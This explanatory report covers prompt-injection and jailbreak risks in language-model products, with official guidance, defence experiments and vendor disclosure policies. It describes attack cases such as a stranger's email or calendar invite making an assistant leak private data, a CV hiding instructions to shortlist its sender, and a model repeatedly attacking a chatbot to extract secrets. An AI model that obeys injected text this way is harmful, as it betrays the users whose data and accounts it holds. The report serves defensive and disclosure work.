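# Known Prompt-Attack Vulnerabilities in Language Models: How Developers and Users Learn of Them

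## Prompt attacks, and what developers and users need to know about them

A prompt attack is any text, image or file made to get a language model to act against the intentions of its developer or user. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a growing number of assistants that read email, browse the web and write code. Prompt attacks have no complete fix, so companies sell products with weaknesses they already know about. People who build on or use those products depend on others to tell them about these weaknesses.

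Suppose a woman asks an assistant with access to her mailbox to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions meant for the assistant, which follows them and forwards a private message to the stranger. Prompt injection is an attack that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. This example is an indirect prompt injection because the attack arrived in content the model was reading for her. She is the victim, but the summary she sees may look normal.

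Something similar has happened with a commercial product. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported that the security company Miggo had found a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant. A hostile calendar invitation could make Gemini expose a summary of a user's private meetings to the attacker once the user asked an ordinary question about the day's schedule. The flaw was fixed after Miggo disclosed it.

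In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker, and any harm falls on people outside the conversation. For example, a person asks a chatbot for help making a weapon, the chatbot refuses, and the person then finds a way to phrase the request that gets an answer.

The two cases also differ in who could have prevented the harm. The company that built the mail assistant could have barred it from sending anything while it processed messages from strangers. The company that trained the underlying model could have made it less likely to act on such text, and the woman's employer could have kept the mailbox disconnected. She could have done very little herself, because she would have had to suspect a message she had not yet opened. Preventing the jailbreak is almost entirely up to the company that trained the model and, to a lesser degree, whoever built the product around it. They can retrain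 the model, add filters or close accounts. A warning would not protect an innocent user, since there is none in the conversation, and a detailed public one might mostly help other attackers. So users as well as developers need to know about injection weaknesses, while it is mainly developers who need to know about jailbreaks.

### Why the model is exposed

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The application's standing instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email all go into that one sequence. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which observes that developers join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt and then treat the output as if a robust boundary had separated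 them. The model has no such boundary, whereas a database can receive a command and a customer's input separately, in a form that guarantees the engine will never run the input as a command.

Developers can label the untrusted part of a prompt and train a model to give priority to the instructions. Both measures lower the chance that an injected instruction takes effect, but neither creates the missing boundary between instructions and untrusted text. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

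The single stream explains jailbreaks less well, because in a jailbreak the request does come from the user and the model fails to refuse it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, contrast traditional software, which runs deterministic instructions that people wrote, with AI systems, which run on probabilistic rules learned from data. Refusal is one of those learned tendencies, so it may hold for requests like the ones in training but fail for a request phrased in a way that training did not cover.

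The damage a prompt attack can do depends on what the model has access to. If a chatbot can only produce text, the most an attack can do is make it produce bad text. An agent, a language model that can use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line to act for a user, can do more. David C puts the upper limit at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. That limit is high for a coding agent. The Hacker News described a critical vulnerability in Cursor, an AI code editor, that could allow an attacker to run code on the victim's machine through an indirect prompt injection.

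### Four audiences and their questions

People who study pilots, plant operators and surgical teams use the term situational awareness for knowing what is going on around you well enough to act. The most widely adopted account, according to IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, is the three-level model that Mica Endsley set out formally in 1995. Perception, the first level, is noticing: a pilot reads the altitude and heading. Comprehension is putting the readings together into a picture of what is happening. Projection is carrying that picture forward to what will happen if nobody does anything. Each level depends on the one below it. (AI safety researchers also use the phrase for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, which is not the sense here.)

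With the mail assistant, noticing means learning that the product has a known weakness. Understanding means working out that the weakness could leak messages, because the assistant can send mail as well as read it. Anticipating means expecting that other attackers will try the same attack, and that a reworded version may get past a filter that stopped the earlier one.

Four groups need to know about prompt attacks, and each needs different facts. A model developer trains a model and offers it to others. An application developer builds a product on a model, often someone else's. A deploying organisation, such as a hospital or a law firm, gives the product to its staff or clients. The end user types the questions. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does by putting Gemini in its own calendar.

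| Audience | Does this affect me? | What could it do? | What can I do now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Which models and versions does the attack work on, and through which means of access? | What is the worst output or action, and how often do attempts succeed? | Will retraining, a filter or an account ban reduce it, and whom do we have to tell? |
| Application developer | Does my product pass outside text to an affected model? | Which data and tools could an attacker reach through my product? | Can I remove a tool, add a confirmation step or change models before the vendor acts? |
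| Deploying organisation | Who here uses the product, and which accounts have they connected? | Which records could leave, and would our logs show it? | Do we restrict the product, disconnect it or accept the risk? |
| End user | Do I use this feature, and have I connected anything private to it? | Could it send, buy or delete something in my name? | Which setting do I change, and what should I check or keep away from it? |

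The last column goes a step beyond Endsley's third level, projection, to choosing an action. The table includes it because a notice is of little use to most of these people if it gives them nothing to do.

Endsley also classified failures of situation awareness, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces her list. Several entries closely fit prompt attacks. The first level includes cases where the data was not available. End users are usually in this position, because the hostile text is in a message they have not read or in a part of a web page that their screen does not show. The second level includes the use of an incorrect mental model. David C reports that many security professionals with web experience assume prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older database attack, and an application developer who thinks so will expect a patch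 that ends the problem. The third level includes over-projection of current trends, as when an organisation has had a quiet year with the assistant it deployed and plans for another. Some organisations never get past the first level. The working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* said that too many adopters of machine learning were "oblivious to their vulnerabilities".

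Model developers have the most data of the four, but they often can't tell what an application developer has connected to the model. In *FLARE-AI*, a paper on reporting systems for AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that neither developers nor deployers can find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings that nobody considered during its development. Outside researchers and users find many of the rest, and someone then has to tell the people who need to know.

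### How ordinary software handles this

Software companies already have a procedure for sharing news of vulnerabilities, called coordinated disclosure. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to violate the security of a system. The person who finds one tells the vendor privately, and it is made public after a fix or an agreed period. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists two questions that recur throughout the process: what should I do in response to this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know.

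Coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually has six steps. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes an idealised version. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives a newer version in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which it wrote with the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK.

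1. Report. The finder sends the vendor a summary of the vulnerability, ideally with a demonstration that it works. CISA recommends a dedicated channel, separate from customer support, and a reply within a set time such as two to three business days.
2. Triage. The vendor checks that the report is correct and judges how serious the problem is. In doing so it should not assume that customers have already put the recommended protections in place.
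3. Embargo. Vendor and finder agree on a period in which neither publishes. When CERT/CC coordinates a case it plans, by default, to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor. Long embargoes carry their own risk, because an attacker may find the same vulnerability independently.
4. Fix. The vendor writes a patch or works out some other protection, and the finder may test it before release. The vendor should also look for other examples of the same kind of mistake.
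5. Identifier. The vendor, or a body acting for it, assigns the vulnerability a unique number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same thing.
6. Advisory. On the agreed day vendor and finder publish notices that state what the vulnerability affects and what those affected should do. CISA wants these outside any login or paywall.

The customers then install the patch. CERT/CC names five main roles in this process (finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator). End users are not one of them and belong to the public that receives the advisory.

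The subject here is weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Much of the current talk about AI and disclosure instead concerns AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, for example, connected the 2026 guide with the prospect of attackers discovering vulnerabilities at "machine speed". Such discoveries may swamp vendors with reports, but a web browser bug found by an AI tool is still an ordinary software bug.

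### Where language models strain the procedure

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI (2024)* argued that applying the procedure directly to machine-learning systems "faces unique challenges". The opposing view, which Piao and colleagues call the outcome-oriented perspective, is that a command that leaks sensitive data has exploited a vulnerability, and the mechanism hardly matters. This works well for the mail assistant, where a private message went to a stranger, but badly for the jailbreak, where no one broke into anything and no private data moved. Even for the mail assistant, it settles only whether the problem deserves a report, and the later steps still face four difficulties.

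Triage depends on the vendor being able to reproduce the problem. CERT/CC warns that some reports on ordinary software are too vague for that. With a language model, even a perfect report may not be enough, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Suppose an attack works on 5% of independent attempts. An analyst who tries it three times has about an 86% chance of seeing no success, and may close the report. Checking a fix takes many more attempts, because the vendor needs about 300 in a row without a success to be 95% confident that the attack now works less than once in a hundred attempts. A single screenshot shows only that an attack can succeed, so a useful report gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a stated test that achieved the attacker's goal.

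The same attack may also work on models that different companies trained separately. Ordinary software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, but vendors can look up who uses that component. With language models, someone has to try the attack on each one. Longpre and colleagues point out that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify every affected company individually. Embargoes also become harder to maintain. CISA notes that a leak becomes more likely as the number of participants grows, and the first vendor to publish details may give attackers a method that still works on its competitors' models.

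It can also be hard to tell which version of a model an attack works on. Many language models run on the vendor's own servers, and the vendor can change them without the customer installing anything or receiving any notice. A fix can therefore reach every user at once, but an application developer may be running a different system from the one they tested a few days earlier. Similarly, when an attack stops working, the person who found it can't easily tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw or the attack failed by chance. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version, the access channel and the location to deal with a flaw, while most reporting systems ask only for the model's name in a standard field.

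CISA's guide, which is not about AI, advises vendors against silent fixes (fixes left out of the release notes), partly because customers are less likely to install them. That reason mostly doesn't apply when the vendor installs the fix, but silent fixes also keep customers from learning about past harm. If the mail assistant leaked messages for three weeks before the vendor quietly improved it, the woman and her employer would never learn that they should check what left the mailbox.

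The last difficulty is that the rest of the procedure depends on a fix, and Piao and colleagues list as an open question whether models can be "patched" at all. Retraining or a new filter may cut an attack's success rate from 20% to 1%, which nearly solves the problem for a user who meets one hostile message a year. But an attacker who can send 300 messages still has a roughly 95% chance of at least one success, again assuming the attempts are independent. The vendor then has to decide whether 1% counts as fixed, when the embargo should end, and what the advisory should tell people to do. CERT/CC cautions that announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until there is one. No one knows when that period will end for prompt injection, so waiting for a remedy would mean indefinitely withholding the warning from application developers and organisations, who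 could at least remove the assistant's ability to send mail.

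## Official guidance on a weakness without a complete fix: the UK cyber agency and the OWASP list

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned people about prompt injection before it had a remedy to offer. David C's December 2025 post for security professionals covers a class of weakness that may affect any application that feeds outside text to a language model, so it includes no patch or list of affected products. The warning can help readers only by changing how they design and run their systems.

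### The comparison with SQL injection

Two years earlier, the agency had said that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). That more familiar attack targets databases that receive commands from programs in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a command that looks up orders under that name. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can change the command, and the database may then return every customer's orders.

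The remedy is to keep the command and the surname separate. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that most SQL databases let the developer write the command in advance with a placeholder, and that nothing a visitor enters there can alter the command. Using these parameterised queries everywhere removes the weakness.

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so it has nowhere to put such a placeholder. David C therefore prefers to compare the model to what security engineers call a confused deputy: a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. For example, a recruiter's system might score CVs and shortlist candidates. A candidate, who can't shortlist himself, hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". This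 is his judgement about how the models work, and he does not claim to have proved it.

He also warns that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query that they could adopt as a fix.

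### What the agency advises

The advice starts with making sure that developers know the attack exists and that whoever owns the risk in an organisation knows no product will remove it. David C writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

The next recommendation, on design, is the most important. He wants developers to rely on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rules whatever the model produces. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a stranger's message, the mail assistant could then do only what a stranger may do, so it couldn't forward anything from the mailbox. The drawback is that the assistant could no longer read an invitation from a new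 client and add it to the calendar by itself.

David C accepts that labelling outside text makes attacks harder. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He is also wary of any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Finally, he tells developers to monitor their systems and log enough to recognise suspicious activity. The logs may need to include the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools. An attacker will probably need several tries to succeed, so a run of failed tool requests may be the first sign of an attack.

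### How well the defences hold

An experiment from April 2026 is relevant to David C's preference for ordinary code. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three secrets, including a database access code, and had a second language model try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round, kept the most successful and reworked them for the next round. Many evaluations instead use a fixed list of attacks, which can't adapt to a defence as a real attacker would.

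Five of the single defences they tested depended at least partly on a model's judgement:

- written rules against disclosure
- a screen for suspicious inputs
- labels around the user's text
- a stated order of priority among instructions
- security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt

After 250 attempts, all five defenses had leaked something, but none had failed completely. When the attacks continued for longer, all five had what the researchers class as a critical leak. The input screen failed first, in round 39, and the doubled security rules lasted until round 277.

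The sixth single defence was an output filter, a piece of ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attempts against set-ups with this filter. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attempts, which would make 30,000.)

That result is weaker than it looks because the filter and the scoring both matched exact text, so both could have missed a reply that gave away a secret in some other form. The filter also works only because the developer knows the secrets in advance, and nobody can list every private message that a mail assistant shouldn't forward. The attacker typed directly to the chatbot, so the experiment did not cover hostile text in an email or a web page. Six of the seven authors have addresses at Swept AI, a company whose testing tools the paper recommends.

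The model-based defences worked much better together than alone. When the team combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, and the worst leak scored too low to include even one secret. Each of these five defences had failed on its own within 2,770 attempts. However, the paper's abstract states that every defence relying on the model eventually broke.

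*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested five add-on defences on ten small open models. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long and elaborate prompts consistently got past them. Both studies support David C's view that such measures reduce the risk without removing it. There is less evidence that ordinary code does better, and the case for it rests mostly on the argument that an attacker can't get around a fixed rule by persuasion.

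### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, is a non-profit foundation known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. In 2023, it first published a similar list for applications built on language models. The third edition came out in August 2026, with prompt injection again in first place. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with contributing to it. The project behind the list has commercial sponsors, including companies that sell AI security products.

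Each entry in the OWASP list explains a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends mitigations. An appendix links the ten entries to nine other frameworks, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). One of these frameworks is CWE, the public catalogue of weakness types, which lists prompt injection as CWE-1427.

Practitioners' judgement alone determined the order of the OWASP list in earlier editions. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote now counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident record for one quarter, and the two gave sharply different results for some entries.

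| Entry | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | How the vote compared with the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, but outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

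To explain the first row, the project's leaders argue in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that teams fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. They may be right, but the count would also be low if victims never noticed successful injections, or if the classifiers filed them under their results, such as a data leak. The published totals don't distinguish between these explanations. A vote records what practitioners worry about, which may differ from what happens most.

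A developer can use the OWASP list to find kinds of failure they hadn't considered and recommended defences. The list doesn't show whether their own product is vulnerable, or which risk matters most for it. Excessive agency ranks third across the field, but it hardly applies to a chatbot without tools and may be the main danger for an assistant with access to payroll. Respan, a company that sells tests of AI agents, suggests going through the ten entries and naming the feature of the product that exposes it to each. If the developer can't name a feature for an entry, either the entry doesn't apply or they have overlooked something.

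Respan also warns that the numbering changes between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 list and now means unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources, so a contract or test report that cites a number also needs the year. OWASP has no legal authority, but auditors and corporate buyers often treat its lists as a baseline. OWASP published a separate top ten for developers of agents in December 2025, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

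### The MITRE ATLAS catalogue

A ranking also doesn't show how one step in an attack leads to another. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to show these connections. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the means), and includes mitigations and case studies. Its entry *LLM Prompt Injection* defines the technique and explains that an injection can give an attacker a foothold for further steps. A developer who reads it can look for a later step to block in case the injection succeeds.

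In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attack patterns involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight, and identified the techniques that attackers relied on. A single defence against one of these techniques is likely to disrupt the most attacks.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, contributed to the most recent phase of work on MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. That phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Outsiders can also propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. The security company Zenity, for example, contributed to a case study of a backdoor that received its commands through an OpenAI service. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, and a new filter lets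 readers separate emerging techniques from mature ones.

The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS to teams planning their defences, because without a shared vocabulary people often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. However, the catalogue doesn't rank its entries by danger, and a case study shows that something happened once, which is weak evidence of how often to expect it.

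### Whether calling the weakness permanent excuses vendors

Wilson told ReversingLabs that the common wisdom now treats prompt injection as being as unavoidable as death and taxes. A critic could reply that this view is convenient for companies that sell language models, because if nobody can fix the weakness, nobody is to blame for leaving it in, and the customer bears the loss. Some vendors already tell their users that the problem will persist.

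The critic is right that a permanent weakness can still be more or less severe. Deep and colleagues also attacked three commercial models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. All three leaked every secret, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 took at most ten rounds to reach their worst leak, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300. Each model acted as its own attacker, so Claude may have been a weaker attacker as well as a harder target. Still, a customer comparing products needs to know about these differences, which the statement "no model is immune" leaves out.

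OWASP advises developers to shift their effort to the rest of the system. "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," it writes in a passage that Invicti quotes, and it asks developers to make sure that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that permissions determine what a fooled model may do, and that developers can set them exactly even though the model is unpredictable. This gives vendors an obligation they can meet even though they can't promise that no message will ever fool the model. The maker of a mail assistant, for example, can promise that the assistant is unable to send anything while it reads a stranger's mail, and a customer can test that promise.

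This reply is convincing for companies that build products, but less so for a company that only supplies the model. Hayes would spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can access, which makes sense for an application developer who can't retrain the model. If model developers did the same, every product built on their models would face more successful attacks. The reply also doesn't help much with jailbreaks, where the answer itself can be harmful and there may be no tool to remove.

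Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, accepts containment in principle but expects the industry to misread it. He told ReversingLabs that security teams will keep adding approval steps, even though an agent behaves differently on each run and nobody can approve behaviour that doesn't exist yet. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. This is a good argument against relying on approvals but a weaker one against limiting access, because a login that opens only one customer's record can't open others, whatever the agent tries.

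### An example: a customer-service assistant

Suppose a developer is building an assistant to answer questions from an online shop's customers about their orders. The shop would also like it to issue refunds. In her first version, the assistant can read the whole customer database, and its prompt tells it to discuss only the current customer's orders. Following the guidance, she assumes that someone will get around this instruction, and she makes three decisions.

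1. **Limit what it can read.** When a customer signs in, the assistant receives a temporary login that opens only that customer's records. The same limit applies when an employee asks it to summarise a complaint, because the assistant is then reading text that the customer wrote. She also takes all passwords out of the prompt.
2. **Let it request refunds but not make them.** Ordinary code checks that the order exists and that nobody has refunded it already, then pays up to £40, and only to the original card. A larger request goes to an employee, who sees the order record itself, since an attacker could have influenced the assistant's summary.
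3. **Watch for failed attempts.** She logs messages, replies and tool requests, and sets an alert for any account that triggers several refused requests. Staff can switch off refunds without taking the whole assistant offline.

A customer who fools the assistant could still get £40 that the shop doesn't owe, or a false answer about the returns policy. The developer can estimate the refund losses for her manager. If the assistant handles 5,000 small refund requests a month and 1% of them are successful deceptions, the shop loses at most £2,000 a month. The manager can compare that with the cost of having employees check every refund. If the loss is too high, the developer can remove the refund tool.

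## Which reports vendors accept: a study of 264 disclosure policies

The developer of the shop assistant can plan for prompt injection without knowing any particular attack. But if a stranger discovers that one kind of message makes her model leak data, she will probably hear of it only if the stranger can report it and the vendor acts on the report. Vendors use disclosure policies to state which reports they want. Many also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. Piao and colleagues looked for the policies of 264 AI vendors and analysed which reports vendors accept and refuse.

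### How the researchers chose and read the policies

The researchers took the vendors from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research company, in nine AI categories, including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. They left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website or sell AI consulting. The sample includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple, DeepSeek and Huawei, but the results may not hold for small companies that build on someone else's model.

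The team searched for each vendor's policy in standard security files on websites, on bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and through search engines. They found a policy or contact details for 168 of the 264 vendors. About 40% of all 264 pay for reports and 16% accept them without paying. Another 21 vendors give little more than an email address.

Of the 168 policies, 48 explicitly mention AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages, and two of them independently coded a random sample of 100. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but the first author then coded the remaining passages alone.

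Piao and colleagues used archived web pages and the bounty platforms' change logs to find 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana followed in 2020, when it began accepting reports of prompt injection. The paper dates this to March in one place and June in another. Both dates are surprisingly early and may be wrong, since public discussion of prompt injection took off only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Seven companies changed their policies in 2023, at least twenty in 2024 and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025.

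### What the policies cover

Of the 264 vendors, 36% have no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18% mention AI in their policies. Model providers do better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel. By contrast, 68% of data science and machine learning platforms have no channel, perhaps because attackers find such products harder to reach than a public chatbot.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

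- Proactive vendors (46) tell researchers what to do with AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or attack types to an existing policy with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
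- Silent vendors (115) have a policy or contact address but have not updated it for AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103) either have no channel (96) or explicitly refuse AI reports (7).

The proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but the researchers found only 48 policies that mention AI.

A vendor whose policy does not mention AI vulnerabilities may still act on a report of one. Cursor has such a policy, yet it has patched a prompt injection flaw in its coding agent. Without a stated policy on these flaws, however, people who find one can't tell in advance whether the vendor will accept their report.

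A finder also cannot always tell which vendor to approach. If the shop's assistant misbehaves, the cause may be in the shop's own code or in a model it rents from another company, and customers may not know which model that is. Piao and colleagues therefore recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model provider or name the AI services they depend on, so the finder can report the problem there.

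Policies that mention AI are also more favourable to researchers. Of these, 67% contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, compared with 18% of the other policies. They are also about twice as likely to commit the vendor to a response time (65% against 31%). However, companies with well-developed policies are more likely to mention AI, kinds of legal protection and response times alike, and the comparison group includes vendors whose whole policy is a contact address, so neither gap shows that thinking about AI makes a vendor more generous.

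The next table shows how many times policies put each kind of report in or out of scope. The paper mostly gives these results as percentages, but the counts are small.

| Kind of report | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation (doing what the account should not allow) | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
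| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements from the model) | 1 | 6 |

Of the seven policies that either accept or reject reports of hallucinations, only one accepts them, so one more acceptance in place of a rejection would double the rate from 14% to 29%. The paper's percentages are also inconsistent. Its introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, while a later passage gives 14%, which matches the count. For harmful output, the introduction's 45% matches the table, but the later 42% does not. None of this changes the overall ranking, in which vendors readily accept reports of stolen data and mostly refuse reports about the content of a model's output.

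That preference does not match the harms people report in public. Piao and colleagues linked about 320 cases from the AI Incident Database to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the cases, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. The real gap may be smaller, because the database depends heavily on news stories, and an offensive chatbot is more likely to make the news than a data leak that the vendor quietly fixed. The researchers recommend that vendors at least track these problems through a dedicated reporting mechanism and share the data with outside researchers, but do not ask vendors to put the problems in scope.

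### Two views of what counts as a vulnerability

These policies reflect two ideas about AI security. One, the outcome-oriented view, is that a data leak is a vulnerability whatever caused it. A company that holds this view can add its AI products to the list of products in scope and leave the rest of its policy unchanged.

The counts appear to support this view, though partly because of the choice of words. When policies define an AI vulnerability by the security goal it violates, such as control over who can read data, they put it in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. Hardly any company would write that unauthorised access to its customers' data is acceptable, whereas "jailbreak" can mean getting a model to produce anything from a rude joke to weapons advice. A policy could also reject "prompt injection" but accept "access to another customer's data", even though a single attack might be both.

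Those who hold this view can also explain the refusals. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop improving the grammar of an abusive letter, so perhaps only our expectations of software have changed. The comparison works for a chatbot that produces insults, but less well for one that gives instructions for making a weapon, because that chatbot supplies content its user didn't have, while a spell-checker only corrects what its user has already written.

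The other view is that model behaviour needs its own channel and its own measures. An engineer who receives an ordinary bug report can change the code, but a report that a model gave harmful advice may call for new training data, a filter or a decision about what the model should refuse. Some vendors already direct such reports to a separate safety address. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a "provocative simplification", that software engineers get the traditional reports while data scientists get the AI ones. They leave the question of who reads them to future work.

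The researchers conclude from statements by OpenAI and Google that vendors ship products they admit they can never fix, at least not directly. OpenAI's statement supports this reasonably well, since OpenAI describes model security issues as unsuited to bounties because they are not bugs that "can be fixed directly". Google's is weaker evidence. It is the source of the study's title and describes abuse risks as inherent to product features, but it comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* and covers all Google products. One of its examples is a flood of fake reviews on Google Maps. Google uses the sentence to describe weaknesses that it *does* pay for, because the feature has to stay and needs protection against exploitation at scale.

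The lack of an AI policy is weak evidence of a vendor's view. Piao and colleagues argue that most vendors seem to hold the first view, because 82% have no specific policy on AI. But nearly half of those vendors have no disclosure channel of any kind, and a company that has never written a policy hasn't taken a position on the question.

### Do the reasons for refusing reports hold up?

Vendors most often exclude an AI report because it shows no security impact (eight vendors) or because the model behaved as expected (seven). Asking for evidence of impact is fair as long as the vendor explains what would count. The more specific reasons are that the attack affects only the user's own session, that staff can't reproduce it, and that nobody can fix it directly.

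The session objection comes from Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review from late 2024. Google argues that jailbreaks typically affect the session of the person who performs them, so their impact on users is hard to assess. However, a serious jailbreak harms people outside the session, so an assessment of user impact will miss that harm. The objection also fails for an indirect injection that changes only what the model writes, because the affected session belongs to the victim. For example, a hostile web page could make an assistant give its user a fraudster's phone number as her bank's.

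Model behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and five vendors give this as a reason for excluding reports. Meta, for example, excludes behaviour that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Google describes cases in which a well-written report and a clear video were not enough, because related models respond differently and an issue can disappear and return as the model's tuning changes. Still, about one in six of the 140 or more AI reports in the first year of Google's programme led a product team to take protective measures, which Google calls similar to the rate across its wider reward programme. Jailbreaks were out of scope, so this doesn't show that jailbreak reports would be equally manageable, but it suggests that AI reports can be useful even when model output is unpredictable.

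Nobody can directly fix many of these problems, but reporting them can still be useful because the vendor can limit what the model is able to do when an attack succeeds. Google pays up to $13,337 for reports of abuse risks in features it doesn't intend to remove, so it would be inconsistent to reject an AI report only because the vendor can limit the damage but not fix the flaw.

Another objection from Google seems stronger to me than any of these, because a bounty usually rewards only the first person to report a bug.

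A vendor that paid for every jailbreak could pay forever without making the model much safer, because there may be infinitely many wordings, and two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness. The vendor can still read unpaid reports or pay on other terms. Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, and Anthropic concentrates its bounty on universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests.

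### The current rules at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

The study's data end in August 2025, and two of the largest vendors have since opened new programmes.

Google (2023) published its first categories of "prompt attacks" in October 2023. It accepted reports of injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or assets, as well as injections into tools whose output is used to make decisions that directly affect other users. Extracting an application's hidden instructions counted only if they contained sensitive information. Jailbreaks and hallucinations in the user's own session were out of scope.

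In October 2025 Google moved these reports into a dedicated AI programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, but that attacks that modify a victim's account or leak sensitive information are in scope. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples that begin with an injection. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. So Google pays for a prompt injection only if it affects the victim's accounts, data or devices, rather than just the content the model produces.

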